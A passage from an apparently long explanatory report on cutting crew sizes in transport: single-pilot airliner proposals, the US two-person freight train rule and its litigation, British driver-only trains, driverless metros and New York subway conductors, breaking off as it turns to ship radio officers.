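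EASA's timetable leaves the two-pilot rule in place in Europe for the rest of the decade. The rule covers all jets in commercial service and any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. A worldwide change would also involve ICAO, the UN body that sets aviation standards, but EASA's terms of reference mention only possible future ICAO work on eMCO.

In the United States, which has its own two-pilot rule, the House of Representatives passed a provision in 2018 to fund research into cargo flights with a single pilot or a remote pilot. The Air Line Pilots Association organized more than 5,000 messages to Congress in 48 hours, and the final law did not include the provision.

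### The unions' case

ALPA now runs a worldwide campaign called "Safety Starts with 2". The European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots, takes the same position: "One pilot means less safety, less security. Full stop." Both say the push for smaller crews comes from a wish to cut costs.

The unions mainly argue that a second pilot matters most in situations nobody planned for. ALPA cites a 1984 Eastern Airlines flight in which the DC-9's right thrust reverser opened just after takeoff and rolled the aircraft to the right. No procedure covered this, but the two pilots shut down the engine and landed safely. The incident is a good example of teamwork, though it does not show that one pilot would have failed.

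Pilots' unions also opposed two-person crews, using many of the same arguments about incapacitation and high workload, yet the two-person cockpit became normal. ALPA says it accepted two pilots on the 737 after rigorous testing showed this was safe. That account is too favorable to ALPA, which threatened a walkout in 1981. This history is a good reason to give the unions' confidence less weight, but it is not evidence that one pilot is enough.

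Opposition among pilots may also have weakened the evidence. The A320 researchers wanted ten crews but found only five after ten months of recruiting. They thought the political sensitivity of eMCO might be one reason, along with the lack of pay and the 3 a.m. start. EASA was also cautious about publicity. Ferraiuolo (2025) writes in *Final report on stakeholder engagement* that the project stayed off social media and out of public conferences because the subject was sensitive.

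### Why going from two to one is different

Removing the flight engineer left two people who could each fly the aircraft. The 1981 Task Force found no fatal accidents from incapacitation, but that record depended on having someone else to take over, which a single-pilot flight would not have. Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), a second pilot would still be on board but might be asleep, and might not be fully alert for half an hour after waking.

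A single-pilot airliner would therefore have to be able to fly and land itself, and to detect almost instantly when it needed to. The pilot would then mostly monitor the automation and make decisions when something unexpected happened. This is a much bigger technical step than automating the flight engineer's panel, because the automation would have to be able to replace a pilot completely, at least for the rest of a flight.

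Another option is to have someone on the ground take over the second pilot's duties. But assigning a ground operator to a single flight from start to finish would save little or nothing compared with a second pilot on board. The saving comes from having one operator supervise several flights, but two of those flights could need help at once. Relying on a ground operator also makes safety depend on a secure and reliable radio link.

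The 1981 Task Force could study a long record of two-person jet flights, but no fleet of comparable aircraft flies with one pilot. The aircraft that regulators now certify for one pilot carry at most 19 passengers, and regulators accept a lower safety standard for them, partly because fewer people would die in a crash.

Building such a record from nothing would take a very long time. If two-pilot airliners have one fatal accident in every 5 million flights, airlines would need about 15 million one-pilot flights without a fatal accident to be 95 percent confident that these flights were no more likely to have one. A fleet of 200 long-haul aircraft, each making two flights a day, would take about a century to make that many.

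Regulators would have to rely on evidence from other sources, such as simulators, minor incidents and the smart cockpit trials. Trials with two pilots could show how often a monitoring system fails to detect that one of them is drowsy, but not how well a pilot copes with an emergency after two hours alone.

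## Crew size on American freight trains

American freight railroads have cut their crews further than the airlines did. According to the Eleventh Circuit, a train carried around five people in the 1960s and two by the 1990s. The dispute today is over whether one is enough. Some small railroads already run trains with one person aboard, so there is a little more evidence about one-person crews on trains than on airliners.

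### What each person did

The engineer drove the locomotive. On a steam engine, the fireman rode beside him, fed the fire, watched the boiler's water level, and looked out for signals on his side of the track, where the boiler blocked the engineer's view. The conductor was in charge of the whole train and usually rode in the caboose at the back, with the paperwork for each car.

The brakemen were named for work that had largely disappeared by the early twentieth century. Before trains had air brakes, they climbed along the roofs of moving cars and turned a brake wheel on each one. Air brakes let the engineer stop the whole train from his cab, but the brakemen still threw switches, coupled cars and watched for smoking wheel bearings. If the train stopped unexpectedly, the rear brakeman walked back along the track with a flag or lantern to warn the next train.

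### Full-crew laws and the diesel

Many states required crews of this size through full-crew laws. In 1907 Arkansas required all but the shortest railroads to run long freight trains with six people: an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen. The law applied even to trains with air brakes and automatic couplers, so legislators had heard and rejected the argument that new equipment made brakemen unnecessary. Rail unions defended full-crew laws as safety measures, while railroads called them featherbedding, or making an employer pay for unneeded work.

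The fireman's job was the hardest to defend, because a diesel locomotive has no fire to tend. Railroads began buying diesels in large numbers in the 1940s and had replaced nearly all their steam engines by 1960. In 1937 the firemen's union had already won a national agreement that put a fireman on any diesel with more than 90,000 pounds on its driving wheels. Like the 80,000-pound rule for airliners, the agreement used weight as a stand-in for workload. The union argued that the fireman was a second lookout who could also fix faults and take over if the engineer collapsed. The railroads replied that on freight trains a brakeman already rode in the cab and could keep watch.

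After four years of failed bargaining, Congress sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration in August 1963 to prevent a national strike. In November, Arbitration Board 282 ruled that railroads could eliminate about 90 percent of firemen's jobs on freight and yard diesels. Firemen with long service could stay until they retired or left, while railroads could dismiss the newest with severance pay. The board left the number of brakemen mostly to local bargaining.

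The award did not override state full-crew laws, as the US Supreme Court later confirmed in a case from Arkansas. In 1968 the Court also declined to strike down the Arkansas laws. It found the evidence on safety conflicting and left the choice to the legislature.

### Proposition 17

In California the railroads took the question to the voters. Voters had enacted part of the state's crew law by initiative, so the legislature could not normally repeal that part alone. Proposition 17 put the arbitration award into effect in the state and repealed the crew requirements for freight, mixed and work trains. It also ended the state utilities commission's power to decide how many brakemen a train needed, according to the summary in *Railroad Train Crews* (1964).

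The measure passed in November 1964 with 61 percent of the vote, 4,074,648 to 2,602,731. Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 17, Railroad Labor Initiative (1964)* describes a yes vote as a vote to "prohibit featherbedding practices", and few voters were likely to favor such practices. Two state senators, including the Senate's Democratic leader, signed the official argument in favor, as did a women's club leader. Two rail union officials signed the argument against, which made it easy to dismiss as self-interest.

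The explanation that the role had become unnecessary fits the fireman well. Contracts and state laws kept the job going for about 25 years after the diesel arrived.

### From brakemen to a crew of two

Most brakemen's jobs disappeared between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, mainly through union contracts. By then radios and better signals had replaced brakemen signaling with lanterns, and trackside detectors found overheated bearings. In the 1980s railroads replaced the caboose with an electronic device on the last car that reports brake pressure to the cab. The conductor moved up to the locomotive and took over the brakemen's remaining work. In return for the unions' agreement, railroads typically paid the remaining crew extra for working short-handed and reduced numbers through retirements and buyouts.

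The national train accident rate fell by more than half between 1980 and 2000, while railroads were shrinking their crews. This is good evidence against a large loss of safety, but it does not prove that the brakemen added nothing, because railroads were also rebuilding worn-out track in those years.

In today's two-person crew, the engineer does nearly everything that controls the train's movement. The conductor leads the crew, keeps track of the cars and their order, talks to dispatchers and deals with anything unusual, such as walking two miles back along the train to a brake hose that has come apart.

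No federal rule set a minimum crew size before 2024. The largest railroads kept two people on their trains mainly because their union contracts required it. In 2014 BNSF, one of the largest, negotiated a deal with union officials to run some trains with only an engineer aboard, but union members voted it down.

### California's law of 2015

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 730* (2015) again required a minimum crew. From February 2016, no freight train or locomotive moving freight could run in the state with fewer than two people. The legislature numbered the new Labor Code section 6903, reusing the number of a section that Proposition 17 had repealed.

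The 2015 law was much weaker than the old one, which had made railroads pay for workers they wanted to remove. It required two crew members but did not name their jobs. Most railroads already used two, so for them the law only prevented a cut they had not yet made.

A first willful violation carries a civil penalty of $250 to $1,000, and a third within three years carries a penalty of $5,000 to $10,000. A conductor at $80 an hour costs $800 for a ten-hour trip, so a first fine could be less than the wage. But a railroad that broke the law every day would soon pay far more in fines than it saved in wages.

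### The federal rule, 2016 to 2024

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) took up crew size after a runaway oil train with a one-person crew killed 47 people in Quebec in 2013. Its advisory committee could not agree on a recommendation. In 2016 the agency proposed a two-person minimum, with exceptions for most existing one-person operations. It admitted that it had no conclusive data on whether one-person or two-person crews were safer.

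When the FRA withdrew the proposal in 2019, it also tried to stop states from setting minimum crew sizes. California's law would have become unenforceable, and no government could have required a second person. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the withdrawal in 2021. It held that the FRA had in effect adopted a national one-person rule without proposing one, and had given no safety or economic reason for overriding the states. The agency's lack of data did not justify forbidding states to require two people, even though it was a reason for the agency not to require them itself.

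The FRA proposed a two-person rule again in 2022 and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5 percent of them in favor. That margin probably reflects how well the unions organized. The final rule of 2024 dropped the proposal's complete ban on one-person crews for trains carrying the most dangerous materials. But it raised the standard for special approval of a one-person train. A railroad must now show that the operation would be at least as safe as one with a two-person crew, rather than "consistent with railroad safety" as the proposal required.

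The Federal Railroad Administration also expects its rule to override state crew laws, because it wants one national standard. If courts agree, the rule adds a mandate in states that had none but weakens California's, because a railroad there could get federal permission to run a train that state law forbids.

### Accident data

The main figures in the 2024 rule are for accidents caused by human error, whose rate rose 41 percent, from 0.95 per million train miles in 2013 to 1.34 in 2022. Both sides in the court case agreed that the largest railroads run all their mainline trains with at least two people, so the increase happened mostly on railroads with two-person crews and cannot show that one-person crews have more accidents. It could equally suggest that a second person prevents fewer errors than people assume. The FRA used the increase more modestly, as a reason for caution about further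 change.

The FRA did not identify any accident that a second crew member would have prevented. The only type it specifically predicted was a lone engineer passing out while the train keeps moving. The rule already addresses that risk by requiring small railroads that use its exceptions to have an alerter, a device that sounds alarms and then applies the brakes if the engineer stops responding.

The railroads' evidence was not much better. In 2019 the FRA relied partly on a study that the railroads' trade association had commissioned from the consulting firm Oliver Wyman. The study found no concrete evidence that two-person crews were safer, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule*. That is weaker than evidence that one-person crews are equally safe, which the Eleventh Circuit noted the railroads had not produced.

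The National Taxpayers Union, which opposed the rule in court, argues that one-person trains have been running safely. But most of these trains belong to small railroads, which run fewer and slower trains, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. The FRA considers two years a reasonable length for a safety record. At the 2022 national rate, a small railroad running 200,000 train miles a year would have a human-error accident about once every four years and a 59 percent chance of none in any two-year period. If its trains were twice as dangerous, it would still have a 34 percent chance of a clean record.

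The rule may produce better data, since railroads with special approval must report each year on the safety of their one-person trains. But the FRA will have already judged those operations safe, so they may not represent what railroads would do without a rule.

### The conductor's mental work

The FRA relied more on research into how crews think and work together. It cited six reports, five of which it had sponsored. One described the engineer and conductor as a "joint cognitive system". Each keeps track of what the train is doing and what lies ahead, so one can remind the other of a coming speed limit or catch a misheard instruction. Other reports covered fatigue and the extra mental demands that new train control technology can place on conductors.

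The railroads' best technical argument for one-person crews is positive train control, a system that automatically brakes a train to prevent collisions, derailments caused by speeding, and entry into work zones. Congress required it on many main lines, with a final deadline at the end of 2020. It guards against many of the errors a conductor might catch. The FRA replied that the system still has outages, and listed eight of the conductor's safety functions that the system does not perform.

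Some of a conductor's most useful work takes place outside the cab. Conductors set hand brakes on unattended trains, because FRA rules do not let railroads rely on air brakes to hold them. Several people told the agency that a conductor can help open a road crossing blocked by a stopped train, and one described an ambulance that would otherwise have waited much longer. This help matters more as trains grow, and some are now nearly three miles long. A former engineer testified that when his horn and bell failed to move a small child off the track, his conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and got the child's attention in time.

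This evidence shows that the conductor does real work, unlike the flight engineer in the jump seat of a DC-6. But none of the six reports compared accident rates, so we can't tell from them how much the risk would rise without a conductor, and in 2019 the FRA found the same reports insufficient. The reports also leave open whether a conductor could do some of the work from the ground. Railroads have proposed putting conductors in trucks, where each could serve several trains. That would probably be fine for a broken hose near a road, but much slower in remote country or when two trains needed help at once.

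### Foreign practice

One-person freight trains are normal in much of Europe, and American railroads cite this as evidence that one-person crews are safe. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because European freight trains are usually less than half a mile long. The driver doesn't have to walk far to inspect one, and a stopped train blocks fewer roads.

In Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto runs iron ore trains about a mile and a half long with nobody aboard, so length alone does not make a crew necessary. But those trains run on the company's own line through nearly empty country and carry a cargo that does not burn or explode, whereas an American freight train may carry chlorine through the middle of a town.

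### The court on missing data

Federal law requires the FRA to issue safety rules "as necessary". The railroads argued that this phrase allows only rules essential to safety, which would mean the agency needed proof before it could act. The Eleventh Circuit's majority instead read the phrase as giving the agency discretion over when to regulate, as long as a rule is reasonably related to safety.

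The majority accepted research, public comments and trends in place of accident statistics, because statistical certainty would have required waiting for crashes. The judges quoted the line "An agency need not suffer the flood before building the levee" from an earlier opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, who is now on the Supreme Court.

Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented, objecting that the FRA had reversed itself on largely the same evidence without explaining why it now accepted reports it had rejected in 2019. She also showed that some of the circumstances presented as new predated the 2019 decision. The study behind the claim about longer trains used data from 2008 to 2017, and the report on uncertain technology dated from 2009. The majority answered that there was no policy to reverse because the Ninth Circuit had vacated the 2019 decision, and that the FRA had explained itself well enough in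 any case.

Branch seems right that the evidence had changed less than the FRA suggested, but the majority's standard did not require much change. It allows a regulator to choose caution when it is uncertain, and the railroads lost because they could not show that this choice was unreasonable.

### What the second person costs

The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mainly for alerters, risk assessments and other compliance work. It included nothing for conductors' wages, reasoning that railroads already running two-person crews would not have to change anything and that any railroad wanting to run with one person could apply for approval.

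The railroads said the rule's largest cost was the savings they would lose. The majority rejected this argument for three reasons. First, the rail safety statute does not explicitly require the FRA to weigh costs, and Congress had removed the word "appropriate", which the Supreme Court had relied on to find such a duty in a case about power plants. Second, the rule lets railroads seek permission to cut crews. Third, the railroads had not supplied a usable estimate. Two of them only repeated figures for the 2016 proposal, which had different terms. The FRA's high estimate for that proposal was $27.7 million over ten years, of which only about $2 million was for extra crew members.

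Branch thought an agency that chooses to publish a cost analysis cannot leave out the most obvious cost. She pointed out that a railroad would have to keep paying two people while it waited for approval. She also noted that the FRA's lawyer had acknowledged in court that the agency expected two-person crews to remain the general rule.

Branch has the better argument on the economics. At the 7 percent discount rate used, the $6.6 million estimate equals about $0.9 million a year, enough to pay about six conductors $160,000 each in wages and benefits. If the rule stopped railroads from cutting even 1,000 conductors' jobs, it would cost them $160 million a year, less what they would otherwise have spent on ground crews. Only part of that cost is due to the FRA, because union contracts would have kept many conductors on board for some time without the rule. But the railroads probably would not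 have sued if the rule affected only six conductors' jobs.

The railroads also worry about competition from trucks. Automation could give trucking companies an advantage in labor costs, according to a study the railroads' trade association submitted. If trucks no longer need drivers, employing a second person on each train will put railroads at a greater disadvantage than it does now.

### Why a Republican administration defended the rule

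The second Trump administration defended a kind of rule that the first had rejected, most likely because Republicans wanted the votes of union members. Neither the technology nor the cost of a conductor had changed enough to explain the reversal. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) reports that in May 2026 President Trump endorsed a bill that would put a two-person crew mandate into statute, as he sought union support for the midterm elections.

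Vice President JD Vance also had a personal stake in the issue. As a senator from Ohio, he helped write an earlier version of the bill after a train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in his state, at East Palestine, in 2023. The administration may also have had a legal motive. If the court had read "as necessary" to mean essential, the FRA would have found it harder to issue any safety rule, including those the administration wanted.

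Two days after the president's endorsement, a House committee voted 54 to 11 to add the rail safety measure to a large transportation bill. All 31 Democrats and 23 of the 34 Republicans voted for it, according to *Trump drops a truth bomb for rail workers safety* by SMART-TD, the union that represents most conductors. The union thought the endorsement made it politically safer for Republicans to vote against the railroads.

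### The bills in Congress

The bill to repeal the FRA's rule, the Train Crew Choice Act, has attracted much less support. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in September 2025 with one cosponsor, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 5135 Introduced* (2025). Burlison accused union leaders of using Washington to get "what they can't win at the bargaining table", according to Trains' *Missouri Congressman again seeks to overturn two-person crew rule* (2025). The unions had in fact won two-person crews in their contracts, but only for the term of each contract.

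The rival bill, the Railway Safety Act of 2026, would prevent the FRA from withdrawing the mandate. Senators from both parties introduced their version in February. It is the third since East Palestine, and neither of the first two reached a Senate floor vote, according to Trains' *Senators introduce new version of Railway Safety Act* (2026). The IAM Union said the House version would require two people on most freight trains of the largest railroads. Railroads and other businesses claim that the whole measure, which covers much more than crews, would cost them billions of dollars, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams "hypocrisy" as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included in transportation*.

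The engineers' union, BLET, wants Congress to specifically require a certified engineer and a certified conductor. The FRA's rule requires an engineer and one other crew member, typically but not necessarily a conductor. A railroad could therefore keep two people on board and still abolish the conductor's job. Naming the job in law would prevent that, but the old full-crew laws also named jobs, and they kept requiring a fireman after locomotives no longer had a fire to tend.

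In July Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy urged the Senate to attach the Railway Safety Act to the long-term transportation bill or to a temporary extension of the existing law. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs one of the committees involved, leaned against adding it to an extension (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language to any highway*). President Trump signed an extension on September 2, which gave Congress more time to negotiate the long-term bill (Jeans-Gail, 2026, *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup*). Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

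## Train guards and metro drivers

Passenger railways have reduced their crews more unevenly than American freight railroads have. Many commuter trains run with only a driver and some metro trains run with no staff, but most New York subway trains still have a driver and a conductor.

### What the guard did

A guard, or conductor, had four safety duties: working the doors, telling the driver when it was safe to leave, protecting the train if it stopped unexpectedly, and helping passengers off in an emergency. Technology has replaced the guard much better in some of these duties than in others.

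Guards used to protect a stopped train by walking back along the line, as American brakemen did, and clipping small explosive charges to the rail more than a mile away. The charges went off under the wheels of the next train and warned its driver. Electrical circuits in the track now show signallers where each train is and keep the signals behind it at red, and the driver can radio the signaller from the cab. This is better than sending a guard on foot, who might not get far enough in time.

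The doors are a harder case. A driver can close them all with one button, and an interlock cuts power to the motors until every door has shut. But the interlock can fail to detect something as thin as a strap or a hand, so someone still has to look along the train before it leaves. A guard does this from the platform or a doorway, while a driver working alone uses mirrors, platform screens, or cab monitors showing images from cameras on the outside of the train.

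Accidents have happened both with and without guards. At Hayes and Harlington in west London in 2015, a driver-only train dragged a passenger whose hand was caught in a door. At James Street station in Liverpool in 2011, a guard signaled the driver to leave while a 16-year-old girl was leaning against the train. She fell under it and died, and the guard went to prison for manslaughter. A driver who takes over the guard's check also takes over this liability, so someone can still be held accountable when there is no guard.

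No device has replaced the guard in an evacuation. In freezing weather in March 2018, trains got stuck for hours near Lewisham in southeast London, and passengers climbed down onto the tracks beside a live rail. Guards might not have stopped them, but a driver busy talking to signallers has little time to reassure people several cars back.

### Driver-only trains in Britain

London Underground's Victoria line opened without guards in 1968. On the main-line railway, British Rail first planned driver-only passenger trains for the newly electrified line between Bedford and London. The National Union of Railwaymen, which represented guards, refused to work them, and the new trains stood idle in sidings for about a year. Service began in 1983, after the unions accepted the change and drivers got extra pay. In 1985 guards narrowly voted against a national strike over further schemes, and driver-only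 operation spread across much of London's commuter network.

In 2011 Sir Roy McNulty's review for the government found that Britain's railways cost far more to run than comparable ones in Europe. It recommended driver-only operation as the default, with a second person only where there was a commercial, technical or other strong reason. The requirement for a guard came mainly from the railway's rule book and union agreements, so the government could pursue the change through its contracts with train companies, without a new law.

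The disputes that followed are confusing partly because people mix up driver-only operation with driver-controlled operation, a broader term for any train on which the driver opens and closes the doors, even if other staff are on board. The Independent gives the example of Lumo's trains between London and Edinburgh, on which the driver controls the doors and other staff travel with the passengers.

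### The Southern dispute

In 2016 Southern, which runs trains between London and the south coast, began transferring control of the doors from guards to drivers. It turned the guards into "on-board supervisors" who would look after passengers. A company statement, *Independent rail safety body concludes no increased risk from driver only operation* (Mynewsdesk), said that technology had made the guard's door duties obsolete. It also argued that a guard on the platform has to look in two directions at once while working the door controls.

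Southern kept the second person, so it saved little on wages at first. The main change was that a train could leave without a supervisor. With guards, Southern had to find a replacement or cancel the train if one was ill or late. The Office of Rail and Road, the rail safety regulator, still accepts this arrangement where a company has assessed the route, according to its *Driver controlled operation (DCO)*.

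The change also made guards' strikes much less effective. When the guards' union, the RMT, began its strikes in April 2016, it could stop many trains. Once Southern no longer needed a guard to run a train, most services continued. The drivers' union, ASLEF, could still close the whole network, and did so for three days that December. Drivers settled in November 2017 for a raise of 28.5 percent over five years and a promise of a second person on board in all but exceptional circumstances. The government collected Southern's fares under an unusual contract and therefore bore most of the cost of the strikes, whereas a company that kept its own fares might have given in sooner.

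Other operators made concessions earlier or avoided a long strike. ScotRail agreed in 2016 that drivers would open the doors and guards would close them. Merseyrail had ordered new trains designed for driver-only operation, but agreed in 2018 to keep a second person on every train. Greater Anglia guaranteed its guards' safety role the same year. In December 2022 the train companies included driver-only operation in a national pay offer, then dropped it from their next one. Since the technology was much the same everywhere, bargaining power and how much disruption each company was willing to accept better explain the differences between them.

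### Boarding and dispatch risk

The best figures on dispatch come from the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry-owned research body. Its measure of harm, "fatalities and weighted injuries", counts ten major injuries as one death. NRI Digital's *Driver-only trains* reports that between 2010 and 2015, trains with conductor-operated doors had 1.35 fatalities and weighted injuries per billion passenger journeys, and trains with driver-controlled doors had fewer.

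British passengers were making about 1.7 billion train journeys a year by 2015. Even if a guard had dispatched every train, a rate of 1.35 per billion journeys would mean harm equal to about 2.3 deaths a year. Differences between the two methods therefore rest on few serious accidents. They also partly reflect where each method is used. Driver-only trains mostly serve busy commuter stations around London, while trains with guards serve many small rural stations, where passengers may be older or carrying luggage.

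An analysis by George Bearfield, RSSB's director of system safety, partly addressed this problem by separating staffed platforms from unstaffed ones. According to the University of Huddersfield, driver-only trains were significantly safer at staffed platforms and slightly safer at unstaffed ones. This is good evidence that removing the guard from dispatch does not greatly increase harm, but weaker evidence that drivers dispatch trains more safely than guards, because companies chose which routes to convert.

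RSSB said in June 2016 it had found no increased risk from "properly implemented" driver-only operation, according to Full Fact's *Rail dispute*. Members of the UK Parliament Transport Committee pressed Bearfield to name the necessary conditions. He replied that they were local, so nobody could give a general list, but that driver-only operation was safe. The chair thought the research had not shown it was "safe, full stop".

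The conditions were quite demanding. For the Office of Rail and Road's *GTR* (2017), inspectors examined Southern's plans and rode with a driver on a newly converted route. Platforms needed lighting of at least 20 lux along their whole length, and some did not yet have it. The driver had to be able to see a small child anywhere beside the train. Crowded platforms needed extra staff at certain times. The camera pictures were adequate but varied in quality, and the regulator told Southern to clean the lenses more often.

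The inspectors also found that cab monitors had an advantage over guards. Southern had tested leaving the monitors on until the train reached about 4 miles an hour, so the driver could watch the platform as the train began to move, which a guard usually can't do after getting back on board. But a train reaches that speed within a few seconds, and a driver looking at a monitor might miss a red signal. Southern judged that the benefit outweighed this risk, and the regulator encouraged drivers to use the monitors.

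The regulator concluded that Southern's method was safe with "suitable equipment, procedures and competent staff". The government's announcement, *Rail regulator to set out national safety framework for train dispatch* (2017), left out those conditions and said the regulator had confirmed that the plans were safe. ASLEF's leader, Mick Whelan, objected that the report "doesn't say it is safe, merely that it can be safe", according to CIHT's *Rail unions reject train operation review*. Whelan was right about the wording, but a train with a guard is also safe only if the guard looks properly. The more serious concern is that a company that removed the guard to save money may later cut spending on cameras, lighting and platform staff too. RSSB has since found that companies' procedures for driver-controlled doors are inconsistent, which causes particular trouble at shared stations, according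 to its *Research helps make train dispatch safer and more efficient*.

### Access and assaults

The RMT rejected RSSB's findings because train companies help to fund and run RSSB. The union published its own dossier on the dangers of driver-only trains. The rail journalist Philip Haigh pointed out that both were interested parties, yet the union was asking people to distrust RSSB's report and believe its own.

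The unions had a better argument about disabled passengers. Someone in a wheelchair often needs a ramp to board, and at an unstaffed station the train's guard or supervisor puts it down. If the driver is the only member of staff on the train, the passenger may be unable to board unless the driver leaves the cab to help. In 2018 it emerged that GTR, Southern's parent company, had told staff not to help a disabled passenger onto a train if this might delay it. Figures on dispatch accidents don't include passengers who were unable to board.

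The unions also argued that guards deter assaults and can help victims. This is plausible, but hard to test by comparing trains, since driver-only services are concentrated in London and run late into the evening. The argument also supports having a second person on board, but not requiring that person to work the doors. Southern's supervisors could deter assaults and help victims too, as long as they were on the train.

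### Grades of automation

Engineers describe metro automation in four grades, according to which tasks the staff still do.

| Grade | How the train runs | Staff on board | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A driver controls speed, stopping and doors, and a protection system can brake the train | Driver, sometimes with a guard | Most older metro lines |
| 2 | A computer drives between stations, and the driver works the doors, starts the train and handles faults | Driver | Victoria line, London |
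| 3 | The train drives itself, and an attendant works the doors and handles emergencies | Attendant, not normally in a cab | Docklands Light Railway, London |
| 4 | The train and its doors run automatically, with supervision from a control room | None required | Lille metro, France |

The biggest practical change comes at grade 3, where nobody sits at the front watching the track, so the railway must keep people and objects off the line or detect them automatically. Most operators of automated lines use platform screen doors, which open only when a train has stopped at the platform. According to International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*, 85 percent of stations on automated lines have them.

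### Lille, Paris and the world total

Lille opened its driverless metro in 1983, with platform screen doors at every station and trains only two cars long. Short trains are expensive if each needs a driver, because the wage is spread over fewer passengers. Because its trains needed no drivers, Lille could run them very often and add more at busy times without calling in extra staff.

Paris took on a harder task when it introduced driverless trains on Line 1, which opened in 1900 and is one of the city's busiest. The metro's operator, RATP, had run the new Line 14 without drivers since 1998. It fitted platform doors along Line 1, mostly at night, and ran the line's first driverless trains in November 2011. These shared the track with trains that had drivers for about a year, and the conversion was complete by the end of 2012.

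Line 1 had about 200 drivers. RATP negotiated with the unions well before the conversion and laid nobody off. Most drivers moved to other lines, and some became supervisors. RATP could do this because it still had a dozen other lines that needed drivers, and it could let numbers fall as people retired. A city that converted all its lines at once could not reassign its drivers this way. The conversion also reduced the unions' power to stop the service. When strikes closed most of the Paris metro in December 2019, Lines 1 and 14 kept running.

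At the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one grade 4 line, up from 13 in 2000. These lines totaled 2,279 kilometers, or 11 percent of all metro track, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) by UITP, the international association of public transport operators. Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* cites a lower UITP figure for the same year, 1,686 kilometers, which probably uses a narrower definition, and forecasts more than 3,400 kilometers by 2030. The total has certainly grown since 2023, as Riyadh opened six automated lines in 2025 and Bačić's *China* describes a rapid increase in that country.

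### Why old lines kept their drivers

Nearly all driverless lines have been driverless since they opened. On a new line, the builder has to buy signals, trains and platform equipment anyway, so automation adds relatively little to the cost. Converting an old line means changing all three together while passengers keep using the line. UITP says a converted line can earn back the investment within a decade if the work coincides with the end of the old equipment's life, but trains, signals and platforms rarely wear out at the same time.

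A line that has not opened also has no drivers to lose their jobs and no union contract covering them. Nobody knows who would have been hired to work there, so those people can't organize or strike.

Still, most new lines have opened with drivers. UITP's figures imply that automated lines made up about a tenth of the growth in metro length between 2013 and 2020, and just under a third between 2020 and 2023. The technology has existed for more than 40 years, so availability alone cannot explain the recent increase. Lower equipment costs, greater confidence after decades of operation, and the preferences of a few governments, especially China's, probably all contributed.

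### New York's conductors

Most New York subway trains have a driver, called the train operator, and a conductor who works the doors from a cab in the middle. The union contract protects the conductor. In 2005 the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) tried running L trains with one person at quiet times, but an arbitrator ruled that this broke the contract. One-person trains do run on the A, G, M and 5 lines and on the shuttles, according to Streetsblog's *Hochul will veto controversial bill mandating two operators on most subway trains*. On several of these, they run only at certain times or on part of the line.

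The Transport Workers Union (TWU) also wants a law requiring conductors. State legislators have introduced versions of such a bill in every two-year session since 2009. In 2025 both houses passed one that required a conductor on any train more than two cars long, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December. She said that one-person operation was safe and that the bill would cost up to $10 million a year, according to Progressive Railroading's *Hochul vetoes two-person crew mandate for NYC subway trains* (2025). Several watchdog, planning and business groups praised the veto in Reinvent Albany's *Groups Thank Governor Hochul for Vetoing Bill* (2025).

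The union's allies then proposed a narrower bill. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9586A* (2026) would require a conductor on every train "except where it is currently permissible" to run without one. The MTA would not have to add conductors to its existing one-person trains, which should remove most of the $10 million cost. But the bill would prevent future savings, which could be much larger. Assuming, in round numbers, that the MTA employs 3,000 conductors at $120,000 each in pay and benefits, the role costs $360 million a year.

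Opponents of the bill rely mainly on foreign practice. Reinvent Albany's *Memo of Opposition* (2026) says that 94 percent of trains in major transit systems have one operator on board or none. It warns that the bill could waste part of the $10.4 billion that two recent capital programs set aside for modern signals. The 94 percent figure is strong evidence that large cities can run metros safely without conductors, but New York's drivers would need cameras and monitors first, because many of the city's trains are about 600 feet long and some platforms curve. The memo also says the bill covers every subway train, but the bill exempts existing one-person trains.

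The case for conductors is mostly about emergencies. The bill's findings cite evacuations from tunnels and bridges, and terrorist attacks. They also say that each train carries an average of more than 10,000 passengers in rush hour. A packed train holds perhaps 2,000, so that figure could only be true if it counted several trips. The TWU adds that uniformed conductors deter crime and can summon police. Its *Keep Conductors on New York City's Subway Trains* reports that nearly nine in ten riders supported a two-person requirement in a poll the union commissioned. Support would probably have been lower if the poll had asked riders to choose between conductors and more frequent trains.

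Both houses passed the new bill in the first week of June 2026 (Stark-Miller, *Subway staffing*, 2026). In August the governor had still not decided whether to sign it.

For now, the union contract may matter more than the bill. In an earlier round of bargaining, the MTA asked for trains without conductors and the union refused, according to TWU Local 100's *Leadership Discusses Record-High $870 Million Contract With Members Across the Transit System*. On November 20, 2026, the local's executive committee rejected a new tentative agreement over tougher penalties for absenteeism, according to The Chief's *Local 100 contract agreement with MTA rejected by union's executive committee* (2026). New York law keeps an expired public-sector contract in force until the two sides agree on a new one, so the delay does not endanger the conductors' jobs. To remove conductors from more lines, the MTA would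 have to offer the union something it wants more than keeping them.

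## Ship radio officers and minimum crews at sea

A ship's radio officer sent and received its messages, at first only in Morse code, and listened for distress calls from other ships. The law came to require one on many ships largely because of the Titanic, which hit an iceberg on the night of April 14, 1912, and sank, killing about 1,500 people. The Californian had stopped in the ice perhaps 10 to 20 miles away, but its only wireless operator had gone off watch shortly before the collision. The Carpathia, about 58 miles away, also had only one operator. He was undressing with his headphones still on when he heard the distress call, and his ship picked up about 700 survivors.

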